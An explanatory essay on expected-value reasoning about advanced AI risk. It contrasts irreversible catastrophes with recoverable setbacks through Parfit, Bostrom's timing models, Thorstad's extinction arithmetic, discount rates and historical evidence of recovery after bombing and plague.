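# Irreversible and recoverable harms in expected-value reasoning about advanced AI

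## What an expected-value comparison of AI outcomes involves

The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. To calculate it, a person lists the possible outcomes, assigns each a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. Governments use this method to assess roads and vaccines. People who study advanced AI (systems that could do most of the intellectual work humans now do) reason the same way when they weigh a large chance of better medicine and higher incomes against a smaller chance of disaster.

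In a hypothetical case, a government must decide whether to let an AI system run the country's payments and electricity, and its advisers foresee three outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss (£bn) | Probability × size (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system works | 90% | +200 | +180 |
| It fails, and payments and power stop for months | 9% | −1,000 | −90 |
| Its operators lose control of it for good | 1% | −5,000 | −50 |
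| Expected value | | | +40 |

The total is positive, so on these figures the government should go ahead. But the two losses are headline sizes, meaning they count only the harm when the event happens, such as deaths or a year's lost output, and leave out any later effects.

Suppose that after a failure, shops and factories catch up on half of the lost output within a year or two. The failure then costs £500bn, and the expected value rises to £85bn. Suppose instead that the failure leaves ministers short of money and public trust, so they hurry other poorly tested systems into service, and this raises the chance of permanently losing control by ten percentage points. That adds an expected loss of £45bn, and the total drops to −£5bn. Or suppose that the government can try the system in one region first and withdraw it, and that a trial would expose half of the dangerous faults before they did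 any damage. If the trial costs nothing, the expected value is £110bn. The three cases start from the same table but differ in whether society recovers the loss, whether the loss changes later risks, and whether the government can revise its choice.

These problems come from incomplete estimates rather than from expected value itself. A complete list of outcomes would include every later effect, and the plain sum would then be right. But people usually estimate a disaster's harm from what they can count soon afterwards, then put that number into the sum as though it were the total.

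Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that an expected value depends on a particular set of probabilities, and that one has to say whether they express a person's own confidence, the confidence that the evidence supports, or objective chances. The choice hardly matters for car accidents, because insurers have long records of them, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, and concedes that estimates of the total risk to humanity rely heavily on subjective judgement. He adds that a very small calculated risk may be much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. For example, if an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed,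 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of the disaster if it is, then the possible flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original figure.

This is a reason to treat the output more as a test of an argument than as a measurement, but not a reason to stop calculating. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture from the Australian Treasury, accepts that expected value is harder to apply where nobody can specify the probabilities, but warns that without cost–benefit analysis economists would have no disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss.

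### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for considering more than the immediate death toll comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He believed most people would think the opposite.

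Parfit argued that the step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone is worse than the step from peace to the 99% war, because extinction would also end the future that survivors could have had. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Counting only deaths reverses Parfit's ranking. With 8 billion people alive, the step from peace to the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the step from there to extinction kills another 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who care about total happiness, and also from people who care little about that total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements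 in these probably lie in future centuries.

The comparison depends on the surviving 1% rebuilding. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad makes this explicit when he retells the story, saying that recovery from the 99% war would take centuries but would happen. If the survivors never rebuilt, most of the future would be lost after that war too, and the difference Parfit saw would mostly disappear. The difference would also shrink if the survivors rebuilt but were then more likely to destroy themselves.

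Parfit's guess about most people has held up fairly well. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked similar questions of 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More did when asked to consider long-term consequences, or when told that extinction would mean missing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering.

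### Permanent harms and the rest

Bostrom grouped the losses that worried Parfit under the term existential risk, which he defined as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes it as lock-in (a state in which institutions, values or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time) to a bad set of futures. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, and both cover extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

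Advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everybody. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive world government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Bostrom describes a rich, technologically advanced future in which people have been replaced by machines that aren't conscious, so arguably nobody is left to enjoy it.

A recoverable setback is a severe harm after which society can regain its earlier level of population, wealth and knowledge. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* calls such harms "endurable", meaning that people either recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. They range from a month-long failure of the banking system to Parfit's 99% war, if the survivors rebuild. Bostrom observes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. This is good evidence that populations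 recover from terrible events, but a population graph can't show whether those events changed later politics and technology.

The distinction between irreversible and recoverable harms is not sharp. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity does escape. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, whether or not the loss turns out to be permanent. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, and the escape counts as a separate, enormous gain. Greaves leans towards such a definition but notes that, under it, a sadist who created a vast number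 of tortured people this century could cause an existential catastrophe that was completely over by 2200, once they had all died. She thinks it may be worth adding a condition of permanence to keep attention on realistic cases.

Expected value helps in assessing recoverable setbacks because it replaces the question of whether society would recover with the question of how much value would be lost. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an online essay, proposes measuring catastrophes that fall short of extinction in "units of extinction". If humanity has a 50% chance of a flourishing future, and a setback would cut that to 45%, the setback counts as a tenth of an extinction. The essay also argues that writers on the subject rarely define recovery and rarely consider anything about it beyond its probability. This criticism seems fair, because we can know that society would recover from a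 harm and still know very little about how much weight the harm should get.

### More than the headline size, or less

A recoverable setback may deserve more weight than the damage visible at the time. A poorer society invests less, so the loss continues into later years. It may also handle the next danger worse and lose options it would have wanted later. But a setback may instead deserve less weight than the initial damage suggests, since people rebuild, catch up on postponed work and learn.

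If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut hospitals across a continent for a month, the immediate harm would be that month's deaths and lost output. Frightened governments might then require tests before anyone releases such a system again, and so prevent something worse. They might equally hand their defences to AI systems that they understand even less. Nobody could predict from the death toll which of these would happen.

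Economists already face a mild form of the problem of how to count a disaster's indirect effects. COVID-19 killed people directly and also damaged schooling, work and culture for years, and Greaves thinks it is at least arguable that any judgement of the pandemic's scale should include these after-effects. Bostrom describes a far stronger form of the problem. He writes that, given how many people might live in the future, one might argue that saving a billion lives matters less for the lives themselves than for its indirect effect on the total risk of existential catastrophe, which he says could be "positive or negative". By the same reasoning, a disaster that killed a billion people might do more good than harm.

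That uncomfortable result depends on two conditions. First, the expected future has to be enormous. Thorstad disputes this, calculating that if humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected future is worth only about four centuries like the present one. Second, someone has to be able to tell whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. Where nobody can, the direct harm is the only part of the sum with a known sign, and it would be reckless to cancel it with a guess about lessons learned.

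### The terms of the calculation

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms are given less weight than present ones. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, sets it at 3.5% for the first 30 years. At that rate £100bn of benefit from AI-designed medicines 30 years from now counts as about £36bn today. The rate has several parts, which HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* sets out as

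$$r = \delta + \mu g + L = 0.5\% + (1 \times 2\%) + 1\% = 3.5\%$$

Here δ reflects impatience alone. μg reflects the expectation that people will become 2% richer each year and so benefit less from an extra pound. L allows for catastrophic and systemic risks that HM Treasury describes as not normally part of an appraisal. Studies of AI risk usually do include such risks, so an analyst who models catastrophe explicitly and also discounts at the full 3.5% may count some of the same risk twice.

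Small differences in the rate matter enormously over long periods. The Australian Treasury lecture notes that at 5% a year one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. It also gives a standard formula that shows where the discount rate enters:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Welfare is the expected sum, over all future time, of the wellbeing people get from their consumption, reduced by a discount rate and multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recoverable setback lowers consumption for a time, while extinction sets the survival term to 0 permanently. In this model, a setback doesn't affect survival unless the modeller adds a link. Much of the disagreement over recoverable setbacks is about whether to add one, and whether a setback should then raise or lower the chance of survival.

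The value of a statistical life is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The measure applies to AI because a 1% chance of human extinction is a 1% chance of death for each living person. According to the lecture, the economist Charles Jones used it to estimate how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Some versions of his model justified spending 1% of GDP a year with no weight on future generations, and his baseline justified more than 8%.

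A level effect raises or lowers output once, while a growth effect changes how fast output grows from then on. If an AI-caused blackout leaves an economy 2% smaller and growth then resumes at its old rate, that is a level effect. If distrust of AI afterwards slows growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, that is a growth effect. Output would be about 2% lower after twenty years than it would have been without the slowdown, and nearly 5% lower after fifty, and the gap would keep widening.

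A change is irreversible if it is impossible or impractical to undo. For example, a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Path dependence means that different early events lead to lasting differences in outcomes, as when hospitals build their records around whichever AI system reached them first and later buyers have to follow. Path dependence can be reversible, since the hospitals could still switch systems, though it would be expensive. Some irreversible acts also have little effect on later outcomes, such as publishing a model that everyone abandons within a year.

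### The order of the steps

Comparing a recoverable setback with a permanent loss starts with deciding whose interests count and over what period, because that determines how much a permanent loss can matter. The next step is to examine the evidence on whether society would recover, and on which early choices would last even if it did. One can then estimate the economic loss from the setback in a growing economy, adjust for any increase or decrease in later risks, and put a value on keeping the ability to change course. Whether a single number can represent all these harms is a question for the end, when it is clear what the number would have to include. A one-year delay of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, is a good test case because it has benefits and drawbacks at nearly every step, and working through it shows which disagreements the calculation can settle.

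## Choosing whose interests count and over what period

Whose interests count determines how much worse extinction is than Parfit's war that kills 99% of people. Extinction is only about 1% worse on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so extinction could be millions of times as bad. In papers 23 years apart, Bostrom worked out what each view implies about how fast technology should develop, and he reached opposite conclusions.

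### The impersonal case for putting safety first

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* starts with what looks like an argument for settling space quickly. Stars emit energy that nobody uses, and a civilisation able to settle space could use it to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, it could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time, and every second of delay would lose about $10^{14}$ potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second, or $10^{38}$ a century.

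But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. If humanity could use the supercluster for a billion years, it would lose a billionth of the total through a one-year delay and all of it through extinction. A delay of 10 million years would reduce the total by 1%, so it would be worth waiting that long to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A utilitarian who counts future people equally should therefore try to maximise the chance that humanity settles space at all, and worry much less about when.

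The huge population figures don't affect this comparison. The number of lives per second multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so it cancels out. The argument depends only on the future being very long and keeping roughly the same value throughout.

The impersonal view also gives recoverable setbacks very little weight of their own. A collapse that took a thousand years to repair would remove a millionth of a billion-year future, the same expected loss as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. On this view, such a collapse matters mostly through its effect on the chance of a later, permanent loss.

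### The person-affecting case for accepting risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves greatly.

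His first model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced it permanently would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability $x$ and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

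$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people live on as software. But the figure depends on superintelligence ending ageing and on everyone receiving the treatment. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

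Few people think the choice is between now and never, so his second model asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $r$ the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

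$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Below that level, launching at once is best. The table lists Bostrom's optimal delays for several starting risks, and the last column gives the level of risk calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
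| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. If risk falls by 10% a year, people who start with a 50% chance of disaster should wait 9.4 years and then accept a nearly one in five chance that everyone dies.

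These results favour haste partly because they assume a constant death rate of 1/40, which implies that about 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year of waiting. But Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population, because most people are still far from old age. With that rate in the formula and a 10% yearly fall in risk, it would be best to wait until the risk was about 6%, rather than 19%. That threshold would rise gradually as today's population aged. Short delays would therefore harm existing people much less than the model implies.

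Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a 3% annual discount rate, which reflects only impatience because the model already includes the chance of dying. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The third gives each extra year less value the more years a person already has, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. With risk falling by 10% a year, the refinements change the best delay as follows.

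| Assumptions, each added to those above | Delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because most of the reward lies centuries away, while the risk of dying at launch is close. The effect is largest when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29.1 years. Doubling the quality of life after launch brings it back to zero, and adding the diminishing value of life-years then raises it to 4.4 years. If life after launch were good enough, discounting would instead favour an earlier launch, because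 impatient people would want the better life sooner.

Better prospects don't justify every risk, though. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, launching would not be worthwhile while the risk was above about 34%, even if life after launch were infinitely good, because waiting would give people a better chance of reaching that life.

Safety progress may also be uneven. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a deployable system exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once it arrives, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and 3.6 months if it starts at 20%. Bostrom sums up his advice to develop the system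 quickly and then pause before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are assumptions, so the scenario shows when a pause would be most useful if progress speeds up as he expects, but it is not evidence that it will.

Existing people also have different interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will and has more to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. The view that a life is complete at about 70 would favour a later one, but he suspects it appeals to people mainly because old age is now so often painful and lonely. Some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom replies that young people love their elders too, so these concerns may roughly cancel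 out.

None of these models gives extinction extra weight for being permanent. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A 20% chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people, although humanity could recover from losing 20% of people but not from extinction. This is the opposite of Parfit's ranking of the two wars, and it follows from leaving future people out.

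Permanence could also matter to existing people because, if they might live for 1,400 years, a thousand-year dictatorship would take up most of their lives. The models leave this out because death is their worst outcome.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. In a note at the top of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". Much of the discussion there was about whether the person-affecting analysis he published could mislead people without the other half.

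Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A count of healthy years omits these wishes, he argued, so in the surgery comparison a planner decides for the patient. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He said that wishes about the end of the world belong in the analysis he had set aside, and that an analyst can set out a patient's trade-offs and still leave the decision to the patient.

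That reply defends the exercise but concedes that the results don't cover everything existing people care about. If a living woman wants humanity to continue after her death, extinction defeats one of her interests. A person-affecting view that counts such wishes would treat extinction as worse than the model does.

Another commenter found the stance unacceptable. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, the commenter said, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments already act on a narrower view, since they spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations and care little about foreigners. The commenter agreed that politicians care less about future people but denied that they are indifferent to them, arguing that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe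 if everybody became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

The infertility case is too narrow to show how much weight future people deserve, but it is a reason to give them some. The survey by Schubert and colleagues fits a middle position, since respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not find it uniquely bad.

Giving even a modest weight to future generations changes the results substantially. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. No case in the original table still favoured an immediate launch.

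Other commenters asked whether existing people might instead live longer through ordinary medical research or cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. One person who replied accepted that progress in either would justify a later launch, but noted that few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has advanced slowly. They added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be devastating for people now alive even if humanity later recovered. So on the person-affecting view, a recoverable setback can matter enormously because the loss to its victims is permanent.

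Another complaint was that the 1,400-year lifespan is arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point, but the result depends less on it than the complaint implied. If risk falls by 10% a year, unlimited lifespans would raise the acceptable risk at launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because waiting for better odds also becomes more valuable when people have more life to lose.

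In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks most people would reject the gamble outright if offered it. No change to the model can answer the objection about consent, because expected life-years can help people decide whether to consent but don't give anyone the right to decide for everybody else.

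The impersonal view has raised a similar worry. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians treating that claim as a guide to policy. Taken literally, it could justify almost any sacrifice now for a tiny, unverifiable gain in safety, just as the 97% threshold could justify risking everyone.

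### Whether AI takeover would empty the future

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argued in January 2026 that *Astronomical Waste* doesn't apply to AI in the way people suppose. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody on Earth to settle space, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist and could build a civilisation and spread through the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the 8 billion people who died, but civilisation would still have a long future, with different inhabitants.

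If so, the main stakes are the lives of people now alive, which could be lost either by building advanced AI or by delaying it. Barnett points out that most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume extraordinary abilities, and that the same abilities could cure diseases and make people rich. The choice then depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk and how many people would die waiting for better medicine. He would accept some delay if it reduced the risk enough, but he thinks the risk is low and that delay would do little to reduce it.

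One common reply is that the AI systems might lack consciousness, like the machines in Bostrom's example. Barnett says this assumes, without justification, that biology has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. But the reply could be right even if machines can be conscious, because the particular ones that took over might not be, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell.

The new civilisation's values also matter. One LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined an alien entity remaking this part of the universe according to values no human would recognise. Even if AI systems were conscious, they could spend the future on worthless things or make one another suffer, though they could also live better than humans would have.

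Barnett's argument therefore requires more than the survival of the AI systems. The long-run stakes disappear only if the AI systems' civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one in expectation. If it would be worth 90% as much on average, a takeover would still destroy a tenth of the future's value. Cutting the probability of takeover by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 1 million years, compared with 10 million if a takeover destroyed all of that value. If the AI future were worth more than the human one, the takeover would count as a gain in the impersonal sum. This suggests that the result depends heavily on a quantity that nobody can estimate well.

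Second, he doubts that anyone can predict what a delay to AI would do over billions of years, since experts who study housing policy with plenty of data still disagree about its effects over 20 or 30. He thinks people should rely on the effects they can foresee, which are mostly near-term, and that anyone who defends delay on long-term grounds must show that its effects would last.

Extinction is a partial exception. As a LessWrong commenter put it, we can be sure a country won't exist if everyone in it is dead. Unlike a forecast about housing, that prediction stays reliable for a very long time. But it is much harder to predict what would replace humans, or whether a particular delay would prevent extinction or only postpone it. Barnett's point is therefore a stronger objection to confident claims about the benefits of delay than to the claim that human extinction would be permanent.

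### How long humanity can expect to last

The impersonal argument also assumes that a humanity which avoids one disaster will go on to have an immense future. Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward* how much this matters. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, $r$, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth $v$. The chance of surviving one century is $1-r$, the chance of surviving two is $(1-r)^2$, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

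$$V = v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+\dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose that some policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $V$ for everything afterwards, which adds up to $v/r$. The policy is therefore worth

$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=f\times v$$

The risk $r$ cancels out, so removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether $r is high or low. If $r$ is 20%, a policy that removes a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If $r$ is 1%, the policy raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth a hundred centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only $v$, the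 value of a single century.

This result is awkward for people who think extinction risk is both very high and overwhelmingly important. When the risk is higher, a policy can remove more of it, but the people it saves will probably not survive long. If the risk stays high, preventing extinction is worth about as much as a good century for the people who would live in it. That is still an enormous benefit, but other large benefits can outweigh it.

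The usual way to restore the larger numbers is to argue that humanity is in a time of perils, a short period of high risk that will end in lasting safety. In an economic model that Bostrom summarises, Aschenbrenner (2020) describes a society advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Superintelligence could also end the period if it reliably protected against war and engineered diseases.

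The next table shows how the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth varies with later risks.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% from the next century | 1 century |
| 0.1% from the next century | 20 centuries |
| 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.1% | 2.8 centuries |

If extinction risk falls steeply to 0.1% per century in the next century, survivors can expect a future worth a thousand centuries, so raising the chance of reaching it by two percentage points is worth 20 centuries. Most of that value disappears if the fall is shallower or takes ten centuries, because humanity would probably die out before it became safe. Anyone who believes the stakes are astronomical therefore has to argue that the danger will end soon and that the risk will then stay very low for a very long time.

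If a successful launch of superintelligence would itself end the danger, the impersonal view leads to a waiting rule much like the person-affecting one. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) in which it is best to wait until the yearly improvement in safety no longer exceeds the risk of some other catastrophe ending humanity first. The main difference is that the risk of waiting is humanity dying out from other causes, instead of individual people dying.

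Suppose this other risk is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. On the impersonal view, the best delay is then about 29 years, and the AI risk at launch is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model gives a best delay of 8 months and a risk at launch of 19%. If the other risk were 1% a year, the best delay on the impersonal view would fall to about 8 years.

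## Judging whether society would recover from a setback

On the impersonal view, a thousand-year collapse is a tiny loss only if society eventually recovers, so an analyst who wrongly expects a recovery could understate the harm by a factor of almost a million. On the person-affecting view, the speed of recovery matters more, because people alive today gain nothing from a recovery that comes after their deaths.

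At least four things may or may not come back after a disaster, and each can return without the others.

| What may come back | Test | Example of a wrong classification |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Do births bring the number of people back to its earlier level? | Counting a country as recovered because people from a ruined neighbour moved in |
| Output | Does output regain its earlier level, and does it also regain its earlier path? | Treating a return to normal growth as proof that nothing was lost |
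| Knowledge and skills | Can people do the same work again with what they have left? | Assuming that manuals can replace the people who knew how to use them |
| Institutions | Do courts, banks and elections work as well as before, and can people still reform them? | Calling a country recovered because its economy grew back under a dictatorship |

Checking only population and output can miss a loss of knowledge. Suppose hospitals leave diagnosis to an AI system for fifteen years and the system then fails. With other software or more staff, the hospitals may treat as many patients as before within a year. But if the younger doctors never learned to diagnose unaided, the skill could take a generation to rebuild. Institutions aren't part of the definition of a recoverable setback, but they need a test too, because rebuilding population, wealth and knowledge would be harder without working banks,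 courts and schools.

### Population after bombing and plague

During the Second World War, Allied bombers destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed some 300,000 people. In a 2002 study, the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein used census figures for 303 cities to test whether the worst-hit ones stayed smaller. They estimated how much of the change in each city's share of the national population between 1940 and 1947 deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, and compared that with the city's later growth up to 1960. The result was −1.05, on a scale where 0 would mean that the losses were permanent and −1 that the cities had regained everything. After also allowing for growth before the war, they found that cities had regained about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

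Much of this recovery was people going home. Deaths averaged only 1% of the population in the cities that suffered any, and most of the other people those cities lost were refugees. Returning refugees can't explain the recovery of Hiroshima, which returned to its prewar growth trend a little later than other cities even though the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of its population. In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained even the industries it had before the war.

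Vietnam was a harder case, because it was already one of the world's poorest countries and the United States dropped more than three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as its air force had used in the Second World War. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 districts. Commanders may have chosen targets that were unusually poor or promising, so the economists used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border that foreign powers drew between North and South Vietnam in 1954, to estimate the effect of bombing. Districts near the border suffered the heaviest bombing for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. People in heavily bombed districts still consumed somewhat less in 1992–93, but their consumption then grew faster. By 2002 the economists could find no robust effect on poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy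 or population density. *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (Miguel and Roland, 2023) corrected a mapping error that had placed the districts about two degrees too far north, and reported largely unchanged findings.

The evidence from other bombed countries is less consistent. According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an article on the research blog Broadstreet, West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not. Central planning may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Vietnam also had a planned economy until the late 1980s and its heavily bombed regions caught up. Miguel and Roland think extra government investment in those regions helped. The evidence from Laos is conflicting. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reports that American bombing has held back the country's growth, whereas Yamada and Yamada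 (2019), who compared villages by population density and night-time brightness, found no robust effect.

Populations can also recover from much larger losses, given enough time. The Black Death killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352. The economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found that cities on average regained their earlier populations within two centuries, and that good farmland and trade routes helped. The survivors had more land each, and wages rose in much of Europe, so output per person recovered long before total output did. An analyst has to say whether recovery means total output or output per person, because one can recover generations before the other.

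The bombing studies all compare places within one country, so they can't show what the whole country lost. If the war had made every Vietnamese district 30% poorer, a comparison between districts would have found no effect. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this, and note that Vietnam's income per person in 2005 was $3,256, compared with $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but call this speculative because the countries differ in many other ways.

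### Output that resumes growing but never catches up

Economic theory predicts that some kinds of damage should heal better than others. Miguel and Roland use a standard equation for output:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $L$ is labour, and $A$ is productivity, which depends on technology and institutions. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to capital, and economists often set it at about one third. With that value, if bombs destroy half the capital, output falls by about 21%. Because capital is now scarce, each new machine earns about 59% more than before, so people invest and the economy returns to its old path.

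Now suppose that a breakdown of institutions lowers $A$ by 21%. Output again falls by 21% at first, but this time the return on capital falls by 21% too. Investment therefore shrinks, and output eventually settles about 29% below its old path unless someone repairs the institutions. A disaster can also leave people too poor to save and rebuild, which economists call a poverty trap. Miguel and Roland argue that if the bombing of Vietnam didn't create one, other wars are unlikely to.

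Studies of whole countries find lasting losses. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, tracked output after financial and political crises in 190 countries. On average, output stayed about 5% below its expected path after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, about 10% below after a banking crisis, and 15% below when both happened together. They found a partial rebound after civil wars, but none of any significance after financial crises. Mueller (2012) showed that they had coded the civil wars incorrectly. After correction, the estimated average loss from a civil war was 18% of output, larger than for any other crisis in the study.

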